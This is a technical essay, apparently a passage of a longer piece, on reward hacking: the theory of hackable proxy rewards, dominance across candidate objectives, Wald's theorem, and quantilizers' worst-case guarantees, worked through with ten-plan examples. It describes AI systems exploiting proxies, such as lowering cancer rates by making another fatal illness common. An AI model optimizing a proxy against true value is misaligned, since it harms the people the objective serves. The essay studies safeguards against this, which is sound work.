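The setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent moves between states of an environment and collects a reward for each action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Two reward functions are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that they rank in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise. A reward function is *trivial* on the set if every policy in it earns the same expected total reward. Two reward functions are *equivalent* on the set if they rank all its policies identically.

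The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, and an environment in which the agent can reach every state. It also assumes that rewards depend only on the current state and action, and that later rewards count for less. The set of policies must contain an open set, meaning some policy and all others whose action probabilities are close enough to its own. On any such set, two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable only if they are equivalent.

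This also follows from linearity. Skalse and colleagues represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting less. The expected total reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function has a fixed direction in which its total rises fastest. Suppose the proxy counts only an activity x, and the true reward is x + 0.1y, where y is something else the designers value a little. From any policy in the open set, a step that raises x by 0.001 and lowers y by 0.02 raises the proxy by 0.001 and lowers the true reward by 0.001. A step like this exists whenever the two directions differ, and scaling it down keeps it inside the open set. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point using the angle between the directions. Two reward functions rank all policies alike exactly when this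 angle, measured after discarding differences that no policy can affect, is zero.

Restricting attention to policies within some margin of the best, or to nearly deterministic policies, does not help, because each of these sets still contains an open set.

A proxy that never ranks a worse option above a better one can still misrank lotteries over those options. Skalse and colleagues imagine an agent at the middle of three places, which can stay or move to either side. Suppose the true values of the three places, in order, are 0, 4 and 10, and the proxy scores are 0, 1 and 1. A coin toss between the two outer places has a higher expected true value than staying (5 against 4) but a lower expected score (0.5 against 1). For a single choice among options and their lotteries, every comparison carries over if and only if V = kU + c, unless U or V is constant.

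The theorem concerns whether a conflicting pair exists, not how large the conflict is or how likely the agent is to encounter it. A proxy with errors of at most e is nearly always hackable, but maximizing it loses at most 2e of true value. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, partly because it treats a lower proxy score with a higher true value the same as the reverse. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes could score low on the proxy but create enormous true value by solving climate change, though this is very unlikely. They add that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause harm. When Karwowski and colleagues optimized proxies in simulated environments, the true reward eventually dropped in 19.3% of experiments.

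The theorem also doesn't determine whether the maximizer or the quantilizer does better. Suppose that V equals U for all ten plans except the two worst, a1 and a2, whose true values are swapped. U and V are now hackable because they rank a1 and a2 differently, but the maximizer still takes the best plan and gets 10, and the quantilizer with q = 0.5 still gets 8. Skalse and colleagues list quantilizers among possible alternatives to optimizing a reward, but a quantilizer does better than the maximizer only when U and V rank the top plans differently.

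### Finite sets of policies

If the agent can choose only among finitely many policies, harmless proxies exist. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean. If all three rooms are worth 1, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never scores a set of rooms above one that is truly worth more. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together, which are worth more. Rewarding every room equally is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 1.5 and 2. It is not safe if the kitchen is worth 3, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the other two rooms together, but the proxy scores it lower.

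They prove that for any reward function and any finite set of policies, apart from degenerate cases, some other non-trivial reward function is unhackable with it but not equivalent to it. The proof gradually turns the original reward into its opposite. Along the way, some policies must switch order, and they tie just before the first switch. The reward function at that point ties policies that the original ranked differently, but it reverses no rankings. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* slightly corrects the conditions by requiring that the policies' vectors of action frequencies not all lie on one line. Two policies are therefore never enough, because any two non-trivial reward functions rank them either in the same order or in opposite orders.

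A guarantee that covers only a few policies can still be useful. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a corrected proxy is unhackable relative to two policies, the corrected proxy's optimal policy and a reference policy. In effect, if the optimal policy scores higher than the reference on the corrected proxy, its true reward is no lower. The result does not cover policies between these two.

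Randomizing gives the agent options outside the finite set. In the example with three equal rooms, the proxy that ignores the kitchen is safe as long as the robot must choose a definite set of rooms. Suppose instead that the robot can clean the bedroom and kitchen with probability 0.9 and do nothing otherwise. This has an expected proxy score of 0.9 and an expected true value of 1.8, while cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both, so the option with the higher proxy score now has the lower true value.

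The quantilizer's draw is a lottery of this kind, but it still can't beat the maximizer on true value if U and V never rank two of the ten plans in opposite orders. In that case no plan has a higher true value than a10, so no lottery over the plans has a higher expected true value either. Two lotteries can still rank in opposite orders under U and V, though. This can happen to quantilizers with different values of q if their base distributions differ and V either ties some plans that U separates or spaces them unevenly.

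## Dominance across a set of candidate objectives

Designers who cannot write down the true value V may still be able to list the objectives it could be, called the *candidate set*. For example, a government choosing among ten appointment systems for GPs might trust its 48-hour target as a guide to nine of them, but be unsure whether the tenth, abolishing advance booking, would do patients more harm than good. Its candidate set then has two members, one for each possibility.

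One choice *dominates another across candidates* if its expected value is at least as high under every candidate objective and higher under at least one. A choice is *undominated*, or *admissible*, if no available choice dominates it. The available choices include both the options and lotteries over them.

*Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) traces this definition to Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory. In Wald's setting, a statistician must choose a procedure without knowing some parameter, such as the real effect of a drug. One procedure dominates another if its expected loss is no larger at any value of the parameter and smaller at some value. Here the candidate objectives replace the parameter values, and value replaces loss. Unlike statewise dominance, dominance across candidates uses a different measure of value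 for each candidate objective, and each measure already averages over the states.

### Two candidates

Suppose the designers consider two candidate objectives, V0 and V10, for the ten plans. Under V0, every plan is worth its proxy score. Under V10, the same is true of a1 to a9, but a10 is worth 12 less than its score, or −2.

| Choice | Value under V0 | Value under V10 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 8 | 5.6 |
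| Maximizer | 10 | −2 |
| Plan a9 every time | 9 | 9 |

The quantilizer draws a10 a fifth of the time, so under V10 it loses 2.4 points on average, a fifth of the 12 that the maximizer loses. The maximizer scores higher under V0 and the quantilizer scores higher under V10, so neither dominates the other. But a9 scores higher than the quantilizer under both, so it dominates the quantilizer. Nothing dominates the maximizer, because the only way to get 10 under V0 is to take a10 every time.

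On a graph with the value under V0 on the horizontal axis and the value under V10 on the vertical axis, each choice is a point. Plans a1 to a9 lie on a diagonal line from (1, 1) to (9, 9), and a10 lies far below it at (10, −2). A lottery lies at the weighted average of the points of its plans, so the lotteries fill the triangle with corners at a1, a9 and a10. This triangle is the *convex hull* of the ten points, meaning the smallest shape that contains them and every straight line between any two of its own points. With more candidates the graph has more axes, but the lotteries still fill the convex hull. Lecture notes by Henrik Hult prove this in a few lines for any finite number of axes. The notes use losses instead of values, so good choices lie towards the lower left of the graph instead of the upper right.

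A choice dominates the quantilizer if its point lies above the quantilizer's point, to the right of it, or both. The quantilizer's point, (8, 5.6), is inside the triangle, so there are choices both above it and to its right. The undominated choices are those on the edge from a9 to a10, where raising V0 by 1 lowers V10 by 11. The quantilizer with q = 0.2 is halfway along this edge, at (9.5, 3.5), because it draws a9 and a10 equally often. With a larger q it also draws a8, which moves it off the edge.

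The designers in this example know which plan is suspect. They can avoid a10 by giving up one point of score, so they gain nothing by also spreading the choice over a6, a7 and a8. Randomizing looks more attractive if any of the plans could be the bad one.

### Eleven candidates

So for each plan, we add a candidate under which that plan alone is worth 12 less than its score. The bad plan is a1 under V1, a2 under V2, and so on up to V10. With V0, this gives eleven candidates.

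A reader's comment on *infrafunctions and robust optimization*, a LessWrong post about choosing with a set of utility functions, describes sets like this one. For any single action, some function in the set spikes downward there, so that action does badly in the worst case. Randomizing over a range of actions smooths out the spikes.

If a choice picks plan ai with probability pi and has an expected score of U(p), it is worth U(p) under V0 and U(p) − 12pi under Vi. A quantilizer therefore has only two values, the higher one under V0 or when the bad plan is outside its slice, and the lower one when the bad plan is inside.

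| q | Top slice | Bad plan outside the slice, or none | Bad plan inside the slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1 to a10 | 5.5 | 4.3 |
| 0.6 | a5 to a10 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | a6 to a10 | 8 | 5.6 |
| 0.4 | a7 to a10 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| 0.3 | a8 to a10 | 9 | 5 |
| 0.2 | a9 and a10 | 9.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | a10 | 10 | −2 |

Let D be the expected score of an alternative S′ minus that of a choice S. Under V0, the difference in expected value between S′ and S is also D. Under Vi, it is D minus 12 times the increase in the probability of ai from S to S′. So S′ dominates S if D is at least 0 and no plan's probability rises by more than D/12, with at least one of these inequalities strict.

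If D were 0, no probability could rise. Since the probabilities sum to 1, none could fall either, and the two choices would be the same. Dominance across these eleven candidates therefore requires a higher proxy score, and the increase in probability must also be spread thinly over the plans.

Plan a9 no longer dominates the quantilizer with q = 0.5. Its score is 1 point higher, which allows each plan's probability to rise by at most 1/12, or about 0.083, but choosing a9 instead of the quantilizer raises a9's probability by 0.8. Under V9, a9 is worth −3 and the quantilizer is worth 5.6.

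The quantilizer with q = 0.5 does dominate the one with q = 0.6. Its score is higher by 0.5, which allows each plan's probability to rise by up to 0.042, and the probabilities of a6 to a10 rise by only 0.033. It gets 8 against 7.5 under V0 to V4, 8 against 5.5 under V5, and 5.6 against 5.5 under V6 to V10. Narrowing the slice again to q = 0.4 also adds 0.5 to the score, but the probabilities of a7 to a10 rise by 0.05, more than the 0.042 allowed. The q = 0.4 quantilizer does better than the q = 0.5 one when the bad plan is outside its slice and slightly worse when it is inside.

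Every choice that might pick any of a1 to a5 is dominated. If it might pick a5, its probability on a5 can be divided equally among a6 to a10. For each unit of probability moved, the expected score rises by 3, so each plan's probability may rise by up to 0.25, and it rises by only 0.2. Moving probability from a lower plan raises the score even more. The base distribution and every quantilizer with q above 0.5 are therefore dominated.

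No alternative dominates a choice that picks only from a6 to a10, in whatever proportions. Suppose one did, with a gain of D > 0 in expected score. The changes in probability sum to zero, so subtracting 6 from every score leaves D the same. Plans a6 to a10 then score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each of their probabilities rises by at most D/12, so together they add at most (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4) × D/12 = 10D/12 to the expected score. Plans a1 to a5 now have negative scores and started with no probability, so giving them any can only lower the expected score. The gain is therefore at most 10D/12, so it cannot equal D.

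All the slices from q = 0.1 to q = 0.5 are therefore undominated, and q = 0.1 is the maximizer.

The result would be different if the definition ignored lotteries. No single plan dominates always taking a5, because every other plan is worth −2 or less under some candidate where a5 is still worth 5. But the quantilizer with q = 0.5 gets at least 5.6 under every candidate, so it dominates a5. Cheng and Börgers (2023) emphasize this point in *Dominance and Optimality*, which presents a general theory of dominance that compares actions across "situations", which may be beliefs about the world or utility functions. They show that, under certain assumptions, an undominated action is one that is optimal in some situation, provided that mixtures of actions count as dominators.

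### Wald's theorem

Suppose the designers give each candidate a weight, with the weights summing to 1, and judge each choice by the weighted average of its values. In the statistical version of the problem, these weights are a *prior*, a probability distribution over the unknown parameter, and a procedure that is optimal under a prior is a *Bayes rule*. Under Wald's *complete class theorem*, as Shaw (2019) gives it for finite problems in the lecture slides *Statistical Inference*, a rule is admissible (undominated) if and only if it is a Bayes rule for some prior with strictly positive values. In terms of candidates, a choice is undominated if and only if it has the highest weighted average for some set of weights that are all greater than zero.

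One direction is easy. Suppose every weight is positive, a choice S has the highest weighted average, and some S′ dominates S. Then S′ is at least as good as S under every candidate and better under at least one, so S′ has a higher weighted average, which is a contradiction. The weights must be positive because an advantage under a candidate with zero weight would not affect the average.

The other direction is to find such weights for any undominated choice S. The proof uses the graph, with one axis per candidate.

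1. Draw an arrow from S to each of the ten plans. Combining these arrows gives every direction in which the designers can move from S by changing the probabilities. Together these directions form a wedge with its tip at S.
2. A direction is an improvement if it lowers the value under no candidate and raises it under at least one. Since S is undominated, the wedge contains no improvement.
3. A flat surface can separate two convex sets that do not overlap. On a graph with two axes the surface is a line, with three it is a plane, and with more it is a *hyperplane*. The wedge has finitely many flat sides and includes them, so there is a gap between it and the improvements. This leaves room for a hyperplane through S that has every improvement strictly on one side and the whole wedge on the other side or on the hyperplane itself.
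4. The hyperplane consists of the points that have the same weighted sum as S, for some set of weights. Raising the value under one candidate alone is an improvement, so it must raise the weighted sum, which means that the candidate's weight is positive. None of the plans lies on the improvement side, so none has a higher weighted sum than S. Rescaling the weights so that they sum to 1 completes the proof.

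*Aggregation of Pareto optimal models* (2021) supports the theorem with the same picture, drawn for losses.

In the two-candidate triangle, the separating line for the quantilizer with q = 0.2 runs along the edge from a9 to a10 and corresponds to weights of 11/12 on V0 and 1/12 on V10. With these weights, a10 is worth 10 × 11/12 − 2 × 1/12 = 9, the same as a9, and no other plan is worth more.

With eleven candidates, a weight of wi on Vi makes plan ai worth i − 12wi on average. For the quantilizer with q = 0.3 to be optimal, the three plans in its slice must tie, and no other plan may be worth more. These weights achieve this:

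| Plan | Weight on the candidate in which this plan is bad | Weighted average value |
|---|---|---|
| a10 | 0.208 | 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 |
| a9 | 0.125 | 9 − 1.5 = 7.5 |
| a8 | 0.042 | 8 − 0.5 = 7.5 |
| a7 | 0.078 | 7 − 0.9 = 6.1 |
| a1 to a6 | 0.078 each | 0.1 to 5.1 |

The remaining weight, 0.078, goes to V0. No plan is worth more than 7.5, so no lottery is either. The quantilizer is worth 7.5 and all eleven weights are positive, so it is undominated, as the direct argument also showed.

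The same method fails for q = 0.6. Plans a5 to a10 would have to tie, and their common value would have to be below 5 because V5 must have positive weight. The weights on V5 to V10 would then add up to more than (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5)/12 = 1.25, but their sum cannot exceed 1.

To prove their version of the theorem, Cheng and Börgers start instead with an action that is not optimal under any strictly positive weights and construct a lottery that dominates it, a method they take from the economist Peter Fishburn. Their proof also uses a hyperplane, but its coefficients are the probabilities in the dominating lottery instead of weights on the candidates. For the case of q = 0.6, the quantilizer with q = 0.5 is one such lottery.

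The theorem requires finitely many options as well as finitely many candidates. Suppose a forecaster must state the probability p that a coin will land heads, and loses (1 − p)² if it does and p² if it lands tails. Stating 0 is undominated, because any other forecast does worse if the coin lands tails. But if heads has weight w > 0 and tails has weight 1 − w, the best forecast is w, so no strictly positive weights make 0 optimal. Moving from 0 to a small p lowers the loss under heads by about 2p and raises the loss under tails by only p². The directions from p = 0 therefore come as close as we like to a pure improvement under heads, and the gap in step 3 disappears.

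Duanmu and colleagues extend the theorem to all decision problems by allowing weights that are *infinitesimal*, meaning greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. They show that a procedure is admissible if and only if it is at least as good as every ordinary procedure under some prior that gives every parameter value a positive, possibly infinitesimal, weight. In the coin example, if heads has an infinitesimal weight w, stating an ordinary probability p instead of 0 changes the expected loss by p(p − 2w). This is positive for every real p above 0, so 0 is the best ordinary forecast.

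### What "undominated" leaves open

A quantilizer with q = 0.5 and the maximizer are both undominated across the eleven candidates. With equal weights of 1/11 on the candidates, a10 is worth 8.9 and a9 is worth 7.9, so the maximizer is the only optimal choice.

Wald's theorem does not single out the quantilizer either. The weights that make the q = 0.3 quantilizer optimal also make a8, a9 and a10 each optimal on their own, so the maximizer gets the same 7.5. By the linearity proof, every plan in an optimal lottery is also optimal on its own. The theorem shows that such weights exist, but not that the designers have them or should have them.

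Some undominated choices are plainly poor, such as always taking a6. It is worth 6 under most candidates and −6 under V6, while the q = 0.5 quantilizer is worth 8 under V0 to V5 and 5.6 under V6 to V10. The quantilizer does not dominate a6 only because a6 is worth 0.4 points more under V7 to V10.

Which choices are undominated also depends on the size of the possible loss. If a bad plan is worth L less than its score, the argument for a loss of 12 shows that any choice restricted to the top n plans is undominated, where n is the largest number up to 10 for which n(n − 1)/2 is less than L.

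| Loss from the bad plan | Plans an undominated choice may pick | Undominated quantilizers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a10 | q up to 0.1 |
| 2 | a9 and a10 | q up to 0.2 |
| 5 | a8 to a10 | q up to 0.3 |
| 12 | a6 to a10 | q up to 0.5 |
| 50 | a1 to a10 | All |

The maximizer dominates every other choice when the loss is 1, but no choice dominates another when the loss is 50. In that case, the designers could always take a1, the plan with the lowest score, and their choice would still be undominated.

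Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, find the same thing in a more realistic setting, where a policy maker must decide how much of a population should receive a new policy. For example, a country may have estimates of the policy's effect only from other countries, and even unlimited data of this kind may not settle whether the policy would help or harm at home. They prove that in such cases every decision rule is admissible, including one that adopts the policy only when the evidence is against it.

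Their proof starts by assuming that one rule dominates another. For some range of possible effects in the other countries, the policy could be either good or bad at home. A rule that treats more people on average does better if the policy is good and worse if it is bad, so one rule can dominate only if both treat the same share on average throughout this range. When the data are normally distributed, this requires the two rules to make the same recommendation for practically all data, so neither dominates the other.

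If the data can eventually settle the question, admissibility does exclude some rules, including rules that randomize the recommendation. The result also changes if rules are compared at different points. Montiel Olea and colleagues compare rules by their worst expected *regret*, the welfare lost by not taking the best action, for each value of the quantities that the data can determine. On this measure, always tossing a fair coin is inadmissible.

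Adding candidates to the set has a similar effect to increasing the loss. A choice that dominates another must do at least as well under every candidate, so each new candidate can end the dominance. Plan a9 dominated the q = 0.5 quantilizer with two candidates but not with eleven. A new candidate can create dominance only between choices that tie under all the existing ones. If designers include every objective they can imagine, hardly any choice will dominate another.

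Knowing that a choice is dominated is more informative, because it means some other choice is at least as good whatever the true value turns out to be. Shaw comments that nobody would want to use a dominated rule if other considerations, such as the resources each rule takes to compute, are equal. That condition matters for an AI system with far more than ten plans, because the dominating lottery may be hard to find even if one exists.

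Admissibility can also help build a shortlist. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a method that asks people to compare pairs of behaviors and uses the answers to correct a proxy. The method usually compares the policy that is best on the current proxy with a trusted reference policy. One version also keeps an "undominated policy set", which contains the policies that could still be optimal given the answers so far. More answers can shrink this set. If either of the usual two policies is not in the set, or if the two are too similar, this version compares the two most different policies in the set instead.

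### Sets of probability functions

A parallel debate concerns agents who have one objective but no single probability for each event, like Zollman's traveler with the tight connection. These agents compare actions under a set of probability functions instead of a set of objectives. The geometry is the same because an expected value is a weighted sum in both cases.

Anthony DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness*, published in June 2026, summarizes an argument about people who want to do as much good as possible for everyone. The argument is that we understand the consequences of our actions too coarsely to justify ranking any two actions by expected value, so we have no impartial reason to prefer any action to another.

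A lottery over actions can be better than another action under every probability function in a set, even if no single action is. Suppose a donor can fund one of three projects. The first helps 10 patients if a planned clinic opens, the second helps 10 if it doesn't, and the third helps 2 either way. The donor knows only that the chance of the clinic opening is between 10% and 90%. The first two projects each help between 1 and 9 patients in expectation, so neither is better than the third throughout the range. But tossing a fair coin between the first two helps 5 patients in expectation whatever the chance is, so the coin toss is better than the third project under every probability function in the set.

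More generally, suppose there are finitely many actions and the set of probability functions is closed and convex, like the range from 10% to 90%. If an action is neither best nor tied for best under any function in the set, then some lottery over the actions is better under every one of them.

An action that is never the single best, and is sometimes worse than another, is not always dominated by a lottery. Suppose the third project helped 5 patients instead of 2. One of the first two projects would then be better than it at every probability except 50%, where all three tie. But no lottery dominates it, because the fair coin gives exactly 5 at every probability and any other mixture of the first two projects gives less than 5 at one end of the range. So the donor cannot rule out a donation of $5 merely by showing that it never has a higher expected value than both $4.99 and $5.01. The donor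 would have to show that under every function in the set, some available action is strictly better than $5.

The coin toss also has the drawback Zollman found for the traveler, because neither project it could select is better than the third throughout the range.

The rule behind these comparisons is *maximality*, which permits any action unless another has a higher expected value under every function in the set. *defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, from the same Effective Altruism Forum debate, questions whether this is the most plausible rule and cites objections by Levi, by Schervish and colleagues, and by Bradley. It also points out that people who use such a set must already distinguish plausible probability functions from implausible ones, which suggests that they can judge degrees of plausibility too. Designers make the same kind of judgment when they decide which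 objectives belong in a candidate set. If they can also judge how plausible each candidate is, they can use those judgments as weights to choose among the undominated options.

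## The quantilizer's worst-case guarantee

Designers who can't say how plausible each candidate objective is can still compare choices by their *worst-case guarantee*, the lowest expected value a choice can have under any candidate. Taylor's main result about quantilizers assumes that the designers know how much the proxy overrates options on average when people choose as they ordinarily do. Under that assumption, some quantilizer has the best worst-case guarantee of any choice.

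### What the designers know

Taylor writes the true value of an option a as V(a) = U(a) − c(a), where U(a) is its proxy score and the cost c(a) is the amount by which the proxy overrates it. For a GP practice, the cost might be the harm to patients from abolishing advance booking, which the 48-hour target leaves out.

The designers know two things about the cost. It is never negative, so the proxy never underrates an option. And its average over the base distribution is at most some number k:

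γ(a1) c(a1) + … + γ(an) c(an) ≤ k.

The designers do not know which options carry the cost. Carey motivates the second condition by comparing them to a good teacher, who demonstrates anything the instructions leave out. If people rarely do serious harm that U misses, the average cost stays low.

Suppose k = 1.2 for the ten plans. Each has a base probability of 10%, so a single plan can have a cost of up to 12. The eleven candidates from the previous section are the extreme cases, where either no plan has a cost or one plan has a cost of 12. Every other cost function that meets the two conditions is a weighted average of these eleven. A choice's expected value under it is the same weighted average of its values under the eleven, so the eleven are enough to determine the worst case and which choices dominate which.

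### How much a choice can lose

Suppose an agent picks each option a with probability p(a).

1. Its expected cost is the sum of p(a) c(a) over all options. Each p(a) equals γ(a) times the ratio p(a)/γ(a), which measures how many times more often the agent picks the option than people would.
2. Let R be the largest of these ratios. Since no cost is negative, putting R in place of every ratio cannot lower the sum. The expected cost is therefore at most R times the average cost over the base distribution, and so at most kR.
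3. The expected cost can be as high as this limit. Imagine an adversary who knows the agent's probabilities and may choose any cost function that meets the two conditions. The adversary puts the whole cost on the option with the largest ratio, setting it to k/γ(a) there and to 0 everywhere else. The average over the base distribution is then k, and the agent's expected cost is p(a) × k/γ(a) = kR.

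The worst-case guarantee is therefore

U(p) − kR.

A quantilizer never raises an option's probability by more than a factor of 1/q, so if the base distribution's expected cost is k, the quantilizer's is at most k/q. According to MIRI, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and one with q = 0.01 has at most 100 times. MIRI gives the example of an AI system that is supposed to cure cancer but could lower cancer rates by making another fatal illness more common. If people would do this once in a million times, the quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do it at most once in 100,000 times.

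An agent that might pick an option people never choose has no guarantee, because an option with a base probability of 0 can have any cost without affecting the average. The maximizer's guarantee also depends on how finely the designers divide up the options. Suppose each of the ten plans comes in 100 almost identical versions, each with a base probability of 0.1%. A maximizer that always takes one version of a10 has a guarantee of 10 − 1.2 × 1,000 = −1,190. The quantilizer with q = 0.5 randomizes over 500 versions, and its guarantee stays at 8 − 2.4 = 5.6.

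Carey concludes that if an algorithm maximizes a weighted sum of imitation and optimization, its loss has no limit, however much weight it gives to imitation. This is because such an algorithm usually chooses a single option, and in a continuous range of options each one has a base probability of 0.

### The best choice under a cap

Suppose the designers decide that no option's probability may rise above its base probability γ(a) by more than a factor of 1/q. Among the distributions that respect this cap, the q-quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score. It gives the top-scoring option as much probability as the cap allows, γ(a)/q, then does the same for the next option, and continues until the probabilities add up to 1. Any other distribution gives some probability to a lower-scoring option while a higher-scoring one still has room under the cap, so moving probability from the lower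 to the higher would raise the expected score.

Among choices under the same cap, the quantilizer also has the highest proxy score. With a cap of 2, the highest possible score on the ten plans is 8. The maximizer scores 10, but it exceeds the cap by raising the probability of a10 tenfold.

The second step is to choose the cap. For a given q, all choices whose largest ratio is 1/q lose k/q in the worst case. The quantilizer has the highest score among them, so it has the best guarantee. Finding the best guarantee overall therefore only requires comparing quantilizers with different values of q. For the ten plans with k = 1.2, the guarantees are as follows.

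| q | Expected proxy score | Largest ratio | Largest expected cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| 0.2 | 9.5 | 5 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 3.33 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 8.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 1.67 | 2 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 5.5 | 1 | 1.2 | 4.3 |

To find the best q, the designers should widen the slice as long as the next plan scores more than the current guarantee. This works because the new guarantee is a weighted average of the old guarantee and the added plan's score. Going from q = 0.4 to q = 0.5 adds a6, which scores 6, and raises the guarantee from 5.5 to 0.8 × 5.5 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.6. The next plan, a5, scores only 5, so adding it would lower the guarantee.

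The quantilizer's guarantee applies to the rule before the draw. Each plan on its own has a guarantee of −2 or less, because the adversary can put a cost of 12 on it. The quantilizer always ends up with one of these plans, and if it draws a6, the guarantee for that plan alone is −6. Zollman found a similar difficulty with the traveler who flips a coin. The defense of randomizing here is that the costs of the ten plans are fixed before the draw, and whatever they are, the rule's expected true value is at least 5.6.

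### From the best guarantee to undominated

If one choice has a better guarantee than every other, no choice dominates it. A choice that dominated it would be worth at least as much under every candidate, so its guarantee would be at least as high. But every other choice has a lower guarantee. The quantilizer with q = 0.5 has the best guarantee, so this is another proof that it is undominated across the eleven candidates.

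A choice can be undominated and still have a poor guarantee. The maximizer, for example, is also undominated across the eleven candidates, but its guarantee is −2.

The best guarantee must also be unique, because a quantilizer that ties for it can be dominated. Suppose k is 1, so that at most one plan has a cost of 10. The quantilizers with q = 0.4 and q = 0.5 then tie for the best guarantee at 6, but the first dominates the second. If the bad plan is among a1 to a5, or there is none, the first is worth 8.5 and the second 8. If the bad plan is a6, they are worth 8.5 and 6. If it is one of the top four, both are worth 6.

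### If the proxy can also underrate options

Taylor's assumption that the proxy never underrates an option is stronger than necessary. The same guarantee holds if U errs in both directions, as long as the average absolute error over the base distribution is at most k, because the expected loss cannot exceed the expected absolute error.

A guarantee is harder to give if underrated options can offset overrated ones in the average, a case Carey examines. The unknown part of the true value is now V − U, which may be positive or negative. The designers know only that its average over the base distribution is at least −k. At most, they also know a limit on it in one direction.

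Suppose first that U may overrate a plan by any amount but underrates no plan by more than a constant. Quantilizing still gives the best guarantee. With a constant of 1 and k = 1.2, U might underrate nine of the ten plans by 1 and overrate the tenth by 21, since the average overrating is then −0.9 + 2.1 = 1.2. The one bad plan can be much worse than before, so it is best to widen the slice. The best q rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and the guarantee falls from 5.6 to 4.86. Taylor's original result is the case where the constant is 0.

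Suppose instead that U overrates no plan by more than a constant but may underrate a plan by any amount. The quantilizer then has no special advantage. If the constant is 4, the maximizer gets at least 10 − 4 = 6, and an agent imitating the base distribution gets at least 5.5 − 1.2 = 4.3. The quantilizer with q = 0.5 gets at least 8 − 4 = 4. It can do that badly because U may overrate all five plans in its slice by 4 and underrate the other five by 1.6 each, which keeps the average overrating within k.

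Imitation is protected against this because it picks every plan as often as people do, so it also benefits from the underrated ones. An agent that imitates half the time and otherwise takes a10 has a guarantee halfway between 4.3 and 6. Any mixture's guarantee lies between those of the two pure rules, so one of them is always at least as good as the mixture. If the constant were 7, the maximizer's guarantee would drop to 3 and imitation would be best.

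Carey's theorem for this case is worded too strongly. It suggests that no choice has a better guarantee than *either* rule, but when the constant is 4, the quantilizer with q = 0.3 gets at least 9 − 4 = 5, which is more than imitation's 4.3. The proof shows only that no choice has a better guarantee than the better of the two rules.

Finally, if U's errors have no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee, and it is the same 4.3. Any other choice picks some plan more often than people do and another less often. Suppose an agent imitates people except that it picks a10 11% of the time and a1 9% of the time. If U overrates a10 by 1,000 and underrates a1 by 1,000, the errors cancel over the base distribution, but the agent loses 0.11 × 1,000 − 0.09 × 1,000 = 20. With errors of a million, it loses 20,000.

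| Limit on the proxy's errors | Rule with the best guarantee | Ten plans, k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underrates by at most 1, overrates by any amount | Quantilizer | 4.86 with q = 0.7 |
| Overrates by at most 4, underrates by any amount | Maximizer or imitation | 6 with the maximizer |
| None | Imitation | 4.3 |

The assumption that favors the quantilizer suits proxies that leave out harms, such as a trading program's profit. It is less suitable where ordinary decisions have large hidden benefits as well as large hidden harms. MIRI mentions a related weakness identified by Taylor, that quantilizers do poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. When people choose, large benefits may offset large harms, but a quantilizer may keep much of the harm without the benefits.

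In Carey's experiments, quantilizers beat the maximizer even in settings where the theory gave them no guarantee.

### An unknown k

To choose q, the designers need a value for k. In the 2023 post *soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Jeremy Gillen objects that they know neither the cost function nor how much cost is too much.

The ten plans show how much depends on k.

| k | Best q | Best guarantee | Maximizer's guarantee |
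|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 8.5 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 7.33 | 5 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 5.6 | −2 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 2.75 | −20 |
| 6 | 1 | −0.5 | −50 |

The maximizer has the best guarantee if k is small enough, but as k grows, its guarantee falls ten times as fast as that of imitation. The quantilizer loses much less from a moderate mistake about k. For example, designers might set q = 0.5 because they believe k is 1.2. If k is really 3, their guarantee is 2, while the best possible is 2.75. If k is really 0.2, their guarantee is 7.6, while the best possible is 8.5.

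Designers can estimate k by testing the proxy on plans drawn from the base distribution, although a sample can miss rare disasters. If they can put an upper limit on how bad any single plan could be, they can use the sample to calculate an upper limit on k that holds with high probability.

Gillen uses a limit of this kind to set q. The designers start with a learned probability distribution over each policy's possible value and test it on examples held back from training. The test yields a *generalization bound*, an upper limit on the average error over new cases from the base distribution. If no policy's probability rises by more than a factor of 1/q, the average error over the agent's choices cannot rise by more than about the same factor. The agent then chooses the lottery over policies with the best worst case across all the utility functions that fit this limit. A more reliable model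 of value therefore permits harder optimization.

A commenter on the post warns that designers will always be tempted to let an agent optimize slightly more. Each step does little damage, so they may notice only afterwards that they have gone too far. Gillen replies that a value of q derived from theory may be less tempting to adjust than one set by hand.

### A negative guarantee

Every rule has a negative guarantee in the last row of the table. With these ten plans, every guarantee is negative once k exceeds 5.5, the average score under the base distribution. If people's ordinary choices might be harmful on average, no way of selecting among them can be guaranteed to do good.

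Taylor responds by letting the agent do nothing, which counts as a value of 0, and act only if the best guarantee is positive. This requires that 0 on the value scale mean the result of doing nothing, and that doing nothing be safe. The second condition may not hold for a GP practice choosing an appointment system, because it has patients to see even if it chooses none.

### Repeated decisions

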